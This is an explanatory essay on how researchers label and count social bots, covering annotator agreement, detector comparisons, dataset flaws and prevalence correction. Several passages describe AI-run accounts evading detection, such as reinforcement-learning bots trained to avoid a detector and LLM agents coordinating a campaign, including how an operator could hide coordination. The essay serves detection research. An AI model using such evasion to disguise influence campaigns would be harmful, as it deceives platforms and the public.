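The case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows. With three voters who are each right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³ and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³.

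If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. If each is right only 30% of the time, those figures fall to 22% and about 8%. Agreement can't show which case applies to a study, because two annotators would agree on 58% of accounts in either case.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides a good example of the theorem working. Five people who often use language models for writing read 300 articles, half of them written by AI, and their majority vote was wrong about one article. One of the five recognised only 17% of the articles by a new OpenAI model, and none when the model was instructed to make its writing more human. The other four each recognised at least 87%, so the majority vote was still right almost every time.

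Four people who seldom or never used language models for writing did far worse. They labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Adding more people like them would have done little to improve accuracy. An annotator who sees only an account's short posts also has much less evidence than a reader of whole articles.

Even accurate annotators can agree on a wrong label if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models made such similar mistakes that their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would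 have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Human panels did better, with ten people's votes equivalent to four to six independent ones. A team that replaces its annotators with several language models may therefore see high agreement that is only weak evidence that the labels are correct.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, could check agreement against labels by construction, because researchers ran the bots. They used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread messages while avoiding an automated detector. Participants could report accounts they suspected:

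| Reports against an account | Accounts | Share that were bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 228 | 17% |
| 1 | 30 | 47% |
| 2 | 19 | 63% |
| 4 | 7 | 86% |

Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots, though the last row has only seven accounts. But 38 of the 80 bots received no reports, so a lack of reports doesn't show agreement that an account is human.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

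When La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to participants who were better at finding bots, 67% of the flagged accounts were bots, compared with 58% when a single report from anyone was enough. But they needed the true labels to calculate the weights and tested them on the same accounts, so the gain may be smaller on other accounts.

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's accuracy from the votes alone. They were trying to recover patients' true answers from conflicting records. Applied to bots, their model assumes that each account has a hidden true label and that each annotator has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. It also assumes that, among accounts with the same true label, annotators' votes are independent of each other. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the model.

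The usual calculation starts with the majority votes as provisional labels. It scores each annotator against those labels, then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who scored well. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

A small example shows how votes can reveal accuracy. Three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, label the same accounts, and each is equally accurate on bots and humans. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of accounts, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%. Define an annotator's margin as twice their accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives a margin of zero. If mistakes are independent, the product of two annotators' margins is twice their agreement minus one. This gives:

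- Ana × Ben = 0.48
- Ana × Cleo = 0.32
- Ben × Cleo = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's margin, 0.64. Her margin is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 90%. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Cleo.

But 0.64 is also the square of −0.8, so the votes fit equally well if Ana is right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cleo 30%, with every label reversed. The votes can't show which solution is correct, so researchers choose the one in which annotators do better than chance. They have to assume that annotators do, even though that is what they would most like to know.

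That assumption may be false for well-made bots. In Kolomeets and colleagues' VKontakte experiment, students were more likely to call a randomly chosen account a bot than a high-quality account for hire. If most of the random accounts belonged to people, the model would reverse the labels in a mixture of these two groups.

The model also fails when annotators share a mistake. If they all treat a stock photo as the sign of a bot, their votes will be highly consistent, and the model will rate them all as excellent even though it has measured only how well they spot stock photos. Similarly, three annotators following the instructions in the pregnancy study would have been rated highly for finding accounts without personal posts. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method on the language models' votes, and it did slightly worse than a simple majority on the main dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and never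 gained more than 0.8 points on three others.

*TwiBot-22* (2022), a dataset for testing bot detectors, used a related method to combine the outputs of eight hand-written rules and seven detectors, which may share mistakes just as people do. The resulting labels were 90.5% accurate against labels from bot detection experts, five of whom reviewed each of 1,000 accounts. The comparison can catch careless errors, but not bots that the experts also missed.

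### Comparing accounts with one another

After the crowd failed, Cresci and colleagues recommended that annotators compare accounts with one another instead of judging them one at a time. The team had found the social spambots this way. For example, it collected everyone who had retweeted the Rome candidate and compared their timelines. About half, 991 accounts, were bots that behaved alike.

The team then tested several detectors on the Rome and Amazon bots, each group mixed with an equal number of genuine accounts. Its own method, "Digital DNA", turns an account's actions into a string of letters, with one letter for a tweet and another for a retweet, for example, and looks for accounts that share an unusually long sequence.

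| Method | Rome bots found | Amazon bots found | Genuine accounts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One account at a time* | | | |
| The crowd | 8% | 51% | 92% |
| BotOrNot | 21% | 95% | 92% |
| Classifier trained on older spambots | 17% | 41% | 85–86% |
| *Groups of accounts* | | | |
| Clustering, mostly by tweet text | 36% | 31% | 65–70% |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% | 91–95% |
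| Digital DNA | 97% | 86% | 98–100% |

The paper reports that BotOrNot recognized 98% of genuine accounts in the Amazon test, but the paper's other figures for that test are consistent with 92%. Twitter had suspended fewer than one in ten of the Rome bots and almost none of the Amazon ones.

Comparing accounts was not enough in itself. Clustering them by text did poorly because the bots' tweets looked much like other users', and the bots could be distinguished only by the pattern of their actions. The two best results also somewhat overstate how well the methods work. The team had labelled the bots by looking for similar behaviour, which favoured methods that do the same. The clustering by links and retweets originally put every account in one group, and worked only after the team replaced part of the method. Half of each test sample came from a single botnet, which makes a shared pattern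 much easier to find than it would be among a few members scattered across Twitter.

Human annotators could also compare accounts, but only if the sample lets them. The average contributor in the 2017 experiment judged 54 accounts, of which about six would have been Rome bots if the site assigned accounts at random. A contributor who saw those six profiles separately had little reason to check whether they had all retweeted the same politician at the same time. An annotator who sees every account that shared a particular post, and when each one shared it, is much more likely to notice such a pattern.

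AI agents don't need to share a script, so their actions may not match in this way. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network with ten agents promoting a political candidate and 40 playing ordinary users. The ten had a common goal but no instructions on how to coordinate. In one version they didn't know who their teammates were, in another they did, and in a third they also met regularly to vote on strategy. When the ten knew their teammates, their posts became more alike and they shared more of the same content. Knowing their teammates had nearly as much effect on its own as it did combined with the meetings.

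Group comparison can still work when an operator runs many agents that support one another. An operator who wants to avoid it can give each agent the goal without naming the other agents, though this would make the campaign somewhat less effective. The simulation also contained no people, so it doesn't show how well these traces would distinguish agents from human supporters of the same candidate. Real activists also share one another's posts and follow agreed plans, and about half the accounts that retweeted the Rome candidate were not certified as bots. Similar behaviour is evidence of coordination, but showing automation requires further evidence, such as hundreds of accounts reacting within minutes at any hour.

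Agents with different operators may also resemble one another if they use the same language model. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared people and language models in games where players sometimes had to give different answers from one another. The models were worse at this than people, even when each copy took on the age, job and education of a different human participant. An annotator might notice such a resemblance across many accounts, but people who use the same model to write their posts could share it.

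Comparing accounts helps least when an agent works alone. The agent posting about local birdwatching is not part of a team or campaign, and its operator may run no other account. Annotators can compare it with birdwatchers' accounts, but if it posts about the same birds at the same times of day, its behavior will look like theirs.

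## Checking one automated detector against another

Researchers can check one detector against another without human annotators, and can cover far more accounts than people could look at. Cresci and colleagues suggest applying several models to confirm a prediction. As with human annotators, though, agreement is good evidence only if the detectors tend to make different mistakes.

### How a detector turns an account into a score

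Botometer is by far the most used tool in studies of Twitter bots (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020, *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*). Its developers trained it on accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". For each account, the program calculates more than 1,000 numbers, called features. These cover profile data such as follower counts, retweet and mention networks, and the timing, content and sentiment of posts (Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2024, *Unmasking Social Bots*). Training finds combinations of features that separate the two groups of accounts.

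The finished detector calculates the same features for a new account and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A high score means the account resembles the bots in the training data. Version 4, released in 2020, contains several classifiers trained on different types of account, and the final score combines their votes.

Researchers turn a Botometer score into a label by choosing a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite one study that used 0.43 and another that used 0.76, so an account with a score of 0.6 would be labelled a bot in the first and a human in the second. The scale has also changed between versions. According to *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), a threshold of 0.3 in version 3 is as sensitive as 0.5 was in earlier versions.

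### Two detectors that miss most bots

Researchers compare two detectors by the share of accounts that both label the same way, or by kappa. A third measure, overlap (the Jaccard index), is the number of accounts that both detectors flag divided by the number that at least one flags. It excludes accounts that neither flags.

Suppose a sample has 20,000 accounts, and 2,000 of them are bots. Two detectors each find 30% of the bots and clear 95% of the humans, and their mistakes are independent:

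| | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flag the account | 180 | 45 |
| Only one flags it | 840 | 1,710 |
| Neither flags it | 980 | 16,245 |
| Total | 2,000 | 18,000 |

The two detectors agree on 17,450 accounts, or 87%. But each leaves 92.5% of accounts unflagged, and two detectors flagging accounts at random at that rate would agree on 86%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only 0.08. Both detectors flag only 225 of the 2,775 accounts that at least one flags, an overlap of 8%.

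If the detectors instead make identical mistakes, both flag the same 600 bots and the same 900 humans. Agreement, kappa and overlap are now perfect, but each detector still misses 1,400 bots, or 70% of all bots. Neither is more accurate than before, and the second adds no information.

The pair with the low kappa is more useful. Only 40% of the accounts each detector flags are bots, compared with 80% of the accounts both flag. Requiring both flags therefore suits a researcher who needs a small set of likely bots, although it finds only 9% of the bots. Accepting a flag from either detector finds 51% of them but also includes 1,755 humans.

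Disagreement between two detectors sets a minimum for their average error rate. If they use the same definition of a bot and give an account different labels, one of them is wrong. In the first example they disagree on 2,550 accounts, so they must make at least 2,550 mistakes between them, an average of 6.4% of the sample each. Their actual error rate is 11.5% each, because both are wrong on some of the accounts where they agree, so agreement doesn't set a maximum for the average error rate.

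Two detectors may give the same account different labels and both be right if they use different definitions of "bot". For example, a detector of automation should label a newspaper's account that posts headlines automatically as a bot, but a detector of spam should not.

### Detectors often flag different accounts

*Insights into elections* compared the bots that Botometer, DeBot and Bot-hunter found in tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections. The three tools flagged 254,492 different accounts in total, but only eight were flagged by all three. The results differ partly because DeBot looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, while Botometer scores each account separately.

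Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, cite a 2021 study in which bot detection methods also disagreed significantly. The study covered 122,884 Twitter accounts in political debates in five Western democracies, and compared Botometer, another classifier called Tweetbotornot, and a rule that flags accounts for heavy posting. The number of bots and how active they seemed depended strongly on the method. According to the study, neither manual checks nor combining methods solves the basic problems.

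That conclusion is a little too pessimistic about combining methods, because two independent flags are better evidence than one. But nobody knows in advance whether the flags are independent. Manual checks have the same weaknesses as any other human annotation.

*#ArsonEmergency and Australia's "Black Summer"* (2020) describes a case in which the choice of tool affected a news story. During the Australian bushfires, ZDNet reported widespread bot-like behaviour on a hashtag that blamed arson, based on an analysis with Tweetbotornot. The researchers later ran Botometer on 2,512 of the accounts, using its "complete automation probability", an estimate of the chance that an account is fully automated. They suggested that Tweetbotornot might be more general and also respond to troll-like behaviour. If so, a person who posted angrily all day could score high on Tweetbotornot and low on Botometer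 even if both tools were working correctly.

### Asking the platform

Beatson, Gibson and colleagues (2021), in *Automation on Twitter*, used two methods to look for bots among accounts that tweeted #FBPE, a hashtag of British opponents of Brexit. They defined a bot as an automated account that tries to look like a real user. The first method flagged accounts that met at least five of seven criteria, such as averaging more than 72 tweets a day or having a default profile picture. The second was a manual investigation that started from unusual peaks in activity and led to a group of very active accounts created in January 2019.

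| | Fixed criteria | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 324 | 290 |
| Later suspended by Twitter | 17% | 38% |
| Still active, with a Botometer score above 4.5 out of 5 | 31 | 42 |

Only 55 accounts were in both groups, an overlap of about 10%. None of the 50 most prolific accounts in one group were among the 50 most prolific in the other. For each of the roughly 500 accounts that only one method flagged, either that method was wrong or the other missed a bot.

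Stricter criteria didn't improve agreement with Botometer either. When the team required accounts to meet six criteria instead of five, only 16 were left, and none had a Botometer score above 4.5.

Beatson and colleagues took the suspensions as a sign that the investigation was more accurate. They concluded that users can know whether an account is a bot only if Twitter confirms it, through a suspension or an announcement. They are right that Twitter has data outsiders can't see, but a suspension doesn't reveal that data or show that the account was suspended for automation.

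Unless the platform publishes its reasons, a suspension is best treated as the output of another detector. Twitter may also have looked for bursts of new accounts. If so, the investigation's findings would match Twitter's suspensions partly because both used the same clue. An announcement based on login or ownership records would be much stronger evidence.

### One detector on different days

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser compared Botometer's scores for the same accounts over time. They requested scores every day from March to June 2019 and obtained 374,724 valid scores for 4,134 accounts. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament. Most of the bots came from a public list, and many identified themselves as automated. The sample also included accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled, some of which Botometer's makers had used to train it.

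They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Botometer's makers had published an AUC of 0.94, but in this test it was 0.85 across all accounts. Varol's team had also reported 0.85 for a baseline model, so the result is less surprising than the comparison with 0.94 suggests.

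Language made a large difference. The AUC was 0.93 for American politicians and the mostly English-language bots, but 0.77 when German politicians replaced the Americans. It was 0.76 for German politicians and German bots, although there were only 27 of those bots.

Many accounts also changed label during the three months. At a threshold of 0.76, these shares had at least one score above the threshold and one below it:

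| Accounts | Changed label at least once |
|---|---|
| Bots, mostly English-language | 27.2% |
| German-language bots | 22.2% |
| Bots in Varol's dataset | 13.9% |
| German politicians | 7.4% |
| Humans in Varol's dataset | 3.1% |
| American politicians | 0.6% |

Most of the accounts that Botometer classified differently on different days presumably had the same operator throughout, so Botometer was wrong about them on some of those days. Researchers who collected scores on a single day could get a different list of bots a week later. They could also find that Botometer disagreed with another detector merely because they ran the two tools on different days.

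Cresci and colleagues suggest running a model several times to confirm its predictions. Repeated runs would reveal an unstable label but not a consistent mistake, because a detector that misses the same bot every time would pass the check.

Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found only one plausible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted, which suggests that Botometer had too little data to judge them accurately.

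The test has limits, since politicians and self-declared bots are unlike most accounts. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* goes much further and claims that the vast majority of accounts Botometer flags are real people with no automation. Cresci and colleagues object that it relies on a small set of public figures, whose accounts are typically run by social media teams. This objection also applies to some extent to the politicians, but it is harder to apply to the changes of label, because these show errors no matter who runs the account.

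Version 4 has since replaced the version used in this test. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites an AUC of 0.99 for Version 4 in test conditions. An AUC that high may reflect the test data as much as the detector.

### The word "earthquake"

Hays and colleagues examined the public datasets that researchers use to train and test detectors. They tried to sort the accounts with decision trees, which are short series of yes/no questions. On a widely used dataset that Cresci's team published in 2017, they labelled 98% of accounts correctly with a single question.

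The humans in the dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which software replied to people who had tweeted the word "earthquake" and asked about their situation. Those who answered became the "genuine accounts". A detector trained on this dataset can therefore get almost every label right by checking whether an account had tweeted "earthquake", which reflects how the researchers found the humans.

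On TwiBot-20, the best single question for telling bots from humans was whether Twitter had verified the account. Feng's team had labelled every verified account as human, so verification partly determined the labels it was used to predict.

Hays and colleagues then trained a larger model on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one they had left out. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%:

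| Dataset | Most questions per account | Accuracy of the questions | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy after training on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci, 2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| Caverlee, 2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| Gilani, 2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| RTbust, 2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

Simple questions came close to the best models on most of the datasets, but not on the last, which consists of Italian accounts. Its makers had labelled the accounts by the timing of their retweets, which Hays and colleagues didn't have. The model did well on the 2017 dataset, partly because another dataset in its training data contained some of the same accounts, but it did little better than guessing on the other four.

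The datasets differ so much that a decision tree could often correctly classify accounts by the dataset they came from. With seven datasets of spam bots, its balanced accuracy was 75%, compared with about 14% for guessing. Even with six datasets of human accounts, it was 43%, compared with 17% for guessing.

### What bot researchers reply

Cresci and colleagues, who include a creator of Botometer and the main creators of the 2017 dataset, call the comparison unfair. They argue that a question chosen to fit one dataset has an advantage over a detector built to work on many, and that a question about verification uses information that went into the labels. But Hays and colleagues say their questions would not make useful detectors. They use the questions to show that a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a detector works, and the objection about verification supports that point.

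The reply also argues that peculiar datasets are unavoidable. One operator often creates many bots for the same purpose, so they resemble one another. Operators also hide their bots, and nobody can draw a random sample from a mostly unknown population. This explains why a detector trained on one group of bots may miss another, but not the earthquake question, which comes from the way the team found its humans.

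The strongest objection to Hays and colleagues is that they tested only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts, but drew conclusions about the whole field. Researchers had known for years that such detectors do poorly on new kinds of bots, and some had turned to methods that compare groups of accounts. Cresci and colleagues add that platforms have removed accounts because of some bot studies, and that independent removals have matched the findings of other studies. These removals are reasonable evidence that detectors find some real campaigns, but they do not show how many the detectors miss.

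### Why detectors make the same mistakes

Different detectors may have learned from the same accounts. Hays and colleagues found 58 papers that used at least one of the public datasets they examined. If two teams train on the 2017 dataset, both detectors may learn to associate earthquakes with human accounts. They would then agree on the rest of that dataset, and perhaps on many accounts elsewhere, even if neither had learned much about automation.

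Detectors trained on different accounts can still reproduce the same annotator errors. If two teams of annotators both mistake devoted fans for bots, as Wan's annotators may have done, detectors trained on their labels will both flag fans. An annotator who checks the results may make the same mistake, and then both detectors and the annotator will agree on the wrong label.

Detectors can also share errors because they use the same features. Two detectors that both rely on follower counts and posting times will have trouble with the same accounts, such as a bot with a normal number of followers that posts only during the day. La Gatta and colleagues note that detectors are largely limited to static bots, which don't adapt. An operator who adjusts a bot until one detector no longer flags it may get it past others that use the same features, without testing it on them.

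Several detectors can also be out of date at the same time. Cresci and colleagues warn that the accounts in a dataset are probably a few years older than its publication date, and that many new detectors are still trained partly on obsolete data. New examples have also been harder to collect since Twitter closed its academic API. Detectors trained on bots from before 2020 could all fail to flag an AI agent, and their agreement would mainly reflect the age of their training data.

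A more informative comparison would use detectors with different training accounts, different annotators and different evidence. For example, one might examine the text of posts while the other looks for accounts that act together. If researchers have some accounts with labels by construction, they can also test for shared mistakes by counting how often both detectors are wrong about the same account. In the first example, both detectors would miss 49% of the bots if their mistakes were independent. A figure close to 70% would show that the second detector catches almost no bots that the first misses.

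### Two models as the answer key

Some studies use agreement between models to test people. Kenny and colleagues (2022), in *Duped by Bots*, showed 50 Twitter personas to members of the public and asked whether each was a human or a social bot. The team had no independent record of which personas were bots, so it estimated the probability for each one from the agreement of two machine learning models.

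Participants had only a modest ability to tell bots from humans and tended to answer "human". Those with more social media experience did worse, and those with better analytical reasoning did better.

These results show how closely people's answers matched the models', which reflects how well people recognise bots only if the models were right. If both models were wrong about five of the 50 personas, someone who identified all 50 correctly would be marked wrong on five, while someone misled by the same clues as the models could get a perfect score. Experienced users may have scored worse because they were overconfident, or because they noticed things the models didn't. The study can't rule out the second explanation, and the team describes its findings on experience and reasoning as exploratory.

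In a follow-up, *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training*, Kenny and colleagues (2023) found that informative help improved people's performance, while a warning alone did not. This training needs labels that don't come from detectors. Otherwise people may learn to repeat the detectors' mistakes and get higher scores for doing so.

### Attaching uncertainty to each label

Giroux and colleagues looked for a way to tell which of a detector's labels deserve less trust. They used a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each internal weight. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight and gives each account one score. For every account, the Bayesian network draws 10,000 sets of weights and calculates a score with each. The average is the account's score, and the spread measures the model's uncertainty. The network also estimates how much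 uncertainty comes from noise in the data.

The method labels an account only if its score differs from 0.5 by more than three times the uncertainty. An account with a score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.05 is labeled a bot, because the difference of 0.3 is more than three times 0.05, or 0.15. If the uncertainty were 0.15, the difference would have to be more than 0.45, so the method would leave the account unlabeled until someone had more information.

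With Botometer's features, the network's accuracy was 93.9% on all test accounts, and 97.2% on the rest when it held back about 11% of them. With another set of features, based on the sequence of an account's actions and the content of its posts, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 96.6% when about 17% were held back. Based on the published figures, the network would have been right about only 68% to 72% of the accounts it held back, so those accounts were harder to classify. A team with limited money for annotators could have them label those accounts first.

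But the uncertainty is measured against the training labels, which came from 14 public datasets of the kind that Hays and colleagues criticised. Seven of the datasets, which supplied 62% of the accounts, each contain only bots or only humans. Almost half of the bots came from one collection of accounts that post links to pornography, and almost half of the humans were celebrities. A network could therefore classify many of these accounts accurately and with low uncertainty by learning to distinguish celebrities from pornography spam.

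If the labels contain a consistent mistake, the network can learn it and repeat it with little uncertainty. Holding back doubtful accounts also doesn't help with bots whose features closely match those of the labelled humans. An AI agent like this would get a score near 0 with a small spread, so the network would confidently label it human.

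## Estimating how many accounts are automated from imperfect labels

A detector that mislabels many accounts can still give a good estimate of how many bots there are, because missed bots and false alarms partly cancel out. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, chose the threshold for labelling accounts as bots in one of its Twitter studies to get an accurate average. After readers tested their own accounts against the threshold and pointed out errors, Pew's *Q&A* distinguished between estimating the share of bots and identifying individual ones. If Pew had wanted to judge individual accounts, it might have concentrated on avoiding false alarms.

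### Most of the flagged accounts can be human

Suppose 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95:

| | Bots | Humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 425 | 475 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 9,025 | 9,100 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 425 of the 900 flagged accounts, or 47%, are bots. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for it. The value depends heavily on how common bots are. If half the accounts were bots, 94% of the accounts the same detector flagged would be bots.

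At one bot per thousand accounts, the detector would flag about 59 humans for every bot. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, warns that when cases are this rare, even a corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect. The study avoided the problem by applying its correction only to a small group of reports where apparent cases were about a thousand times more common. A bot researcher could likewise count bots only among accounts that spread a particular message, but would miss bots elsewhere.

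### Correcting the count

In the example, a researcher who reported the flagged share would say that 9% of accounts were bots, almost twice the true figure. A correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 removes this error. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by adding up the correct flags and the false alarms:

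flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%. The correction estimates how many accounts are bots but doesn't show which of the 900 flagged accounts are bots.

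*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used the formula to estimate what share of "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, have security vulnerabilities. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of skills. On a validation set of 200 skills, it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and correctly labeled 94.2% of the safe ones as safe. The corrected estimate was 26.5%, close to the original figure because the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out. The same steps would work for AI-run accounts if a team had a validation set of accounts whose operators it knew.

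A small validation set can leave the corrected figure very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were consistent with no infections. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV.

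### Well-disguised agents

The correction works badly when bots are hard to recognise. In the 2017 crowd experiment, annotators had a sensitivity of 0.24 for social spambots and a specificity of 0.92. Suppose annotators with those error rates flag 9.6% of a new sample. The estimated share of bots is (0.096 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.24 + 0.92 − 1), or 10%. If the annotators' specificity is really 0.94, the estimate doubles to 20%. If it is 0.904, the estimate is zero, and if it is lower still, the estimate is negative. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that the formula often gives negative results.

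These annotators would flag 8% of accounts if none were bots and 24% if all were. Because these figures are only 16 percentage points apart, an error of one point in the flagged share changes the estimated share of bots by about six points. For the detector in the first example, the figures are 80 points apart, so the same error changes the estimate by 1.25 points.

Sampling error alone makes the 10% estimate very imprecise. If the annotators label 10,000 accounts, and their error rates are estimated from as many test accounts as the 2017 experiment used, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%. For the first detector, with the same numbers of accounts, the interval runs from 3.5% to 6.5%.

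More test accounts would narrow the interval, but only if they resembled the bots in the new sample. The crowd's 24% was an average over three very different groups. If all the bots in the new sample were like the Amazon ones, of which the crowd recognised 51%, the estimate would be 4%. If they were like the Talnts ones, of which it recognised about 17%, the estimate would be 18%. If they were like the Rome ones, which the crowd flagged exactly as often as real people, the flagged share would be about 8% however many bots there were, and the formula would divide by zero.

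Edwards and colleagues say that the error rates must be "transportable", meaning that they also hold in the population under study. Researchers cannot measure sensitivity on agents that nobody has yet identified as automated. They can run their own agents and measure how many the annotators find, but must then assume that other operators' agents are about as easy to recognise.

A low flagged share is not reassuring either. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch, it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a checker does not indicate how many failures there were.

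### Reporting a range

Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates and dropping combinations that could not have produced the observed result. If annotators flag 9.6% of accounts, some of the possible estimates are:

| | Specificity 0.91 | Specificity 0.92 | Specificity 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.24 | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity 0.50 | 1.5% | 4% | 8% |
| Sensitivity 0.80 | 0.8% | 2% | 5% |

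A table like this is more useful than a single figure, because readers can see which assumption produces which answer.

Researchers can also report a minimum without knowing the sensitivity. If specificity is 0.92, at least 1.7% of the accounts must be bots, since that is the estimate when annotators find every bot. Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity because researchers can recruit people, though they need a wider variety of people than one active community provides. They can't report a comparable maximum, because annotators could have missed a very large number of bots.

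### Two published figures and their thresholds

Varol and colleagues estimated that 9% to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots, counting an account as active if it had at least 200 tweets in total and 90 in a three-month period. For each model, they chose the score threshold that gave the highest accuracy and counted the accounts above it. A model trained only on older bots caught with honeypots gave 9%, and one trained only on the volunteers' labels gave up to 15%. The range therefore reflects differences in training data and is not a margin of error. Varol and colleagues call even 15% conservative because sophisticated bots may have fooled the annotators, but false alarms could equally have made it too high.

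We can't use the paper's own error rates to work out how many accounts are automated. Measured against the annotators' labels, the detector wrongly flagged 15% of humans and missed 11% of bots. If those rates applied to all active accounts, correcting for them would turn the 15% estimate into zero and the 9% estimate into a negative number. They almost certainly didn't apply to all active accounts, because the labelled sample contained a much larger share of accounts with middling scores, which are the hardest to classify.

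Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) examined 1.2 million tweeted links to popular websites and attributed 66% of them to suspected bots. Pew counted an account as a suspected bot if its Botometer score was at least 0.43, a threshold that Botometer's makers had found to work well. Pew then tested this threshold on accounts labelled by people. The most accurate threshold was 0.37 for 100 accounts that Pew labelled itself, and about 0.42 for 206 accounts that two outside groups had labelled. Even at the best threshold, Botometer agreed with the outside groups on only about 78% of accounts.

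Botometer treated scores from 0.40 to 0.60 as uncertain, according to Engadget's *Study says Twitter bots share 66 percent of links to popular websites* (2018). The article also mentions a journalist who wrote all his own tweets and scored 0.37. The threshold Pew used didn't classify him as a bot, but the one that best fitted Pew's own labels would have.

Pew's method was better at estimating an average than this suggests. At a threshold of 0.37, Pew's coders had labeled 82% of the flagged accounts as bots, and Botometer flagged 86% of the accounts they had labeled as bots. It therefore flagged only about 5% more accounts than the coders did. This supports a count of accounts more than it supports the 66%, which is a share of links. Pew's figures on suspensions imply that Botometer flagged roughly 43% of the accounts, so the share of links could be wrong by much more if it tended to misclassify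 the busiest ones.

### Does a threshold assume the answer?

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that counting accounts above a threshold is circular. The threshold that minimizes errors depends on how common bots are, and is higher when they are rare. Choosing a threshold therefore means assuming a share of bots, which is what the researcher wants to measure. When they ran Botometer on 521,991 followers of German political parties, 67% were "bots" at a threshold of 0.5 and 51.8% at 0.76. An earlier study of the same parties' followers found 9.9% at 0.76, though Botometer's scores change over time.

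Botometer's "complete automation probability" is circular in this way. It assumes that 15% of accounts are bots, and *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* traces that figure to the estimate by Varol and colleagues, who made it with an earlier version of the same detector.

The argument is right about flagged shares, but it doesn't apply to a corrected estimate if the error rates are known independently. Suppose again that 5% of accounts are bots:

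| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.80 | 23.8% | 5% |
| Medium | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9.0% | 5% |
| High | 0.50 | 0.99 | 3.5% | 5% |

The corrected share stays the same even though the flagged share varies almost sevenfold. Gallwitz and Kreil are therefore too pessimistic when they say that a reliable estimate requires a detector that separates bots from humans almost perfectly.

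The error rates have to come from accounts whose labels are known by construction or from records. If they come from annotators, the estimate can become circular again. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that annotators who have read about armies of bots expect to find many, and may label accounts accordingly.

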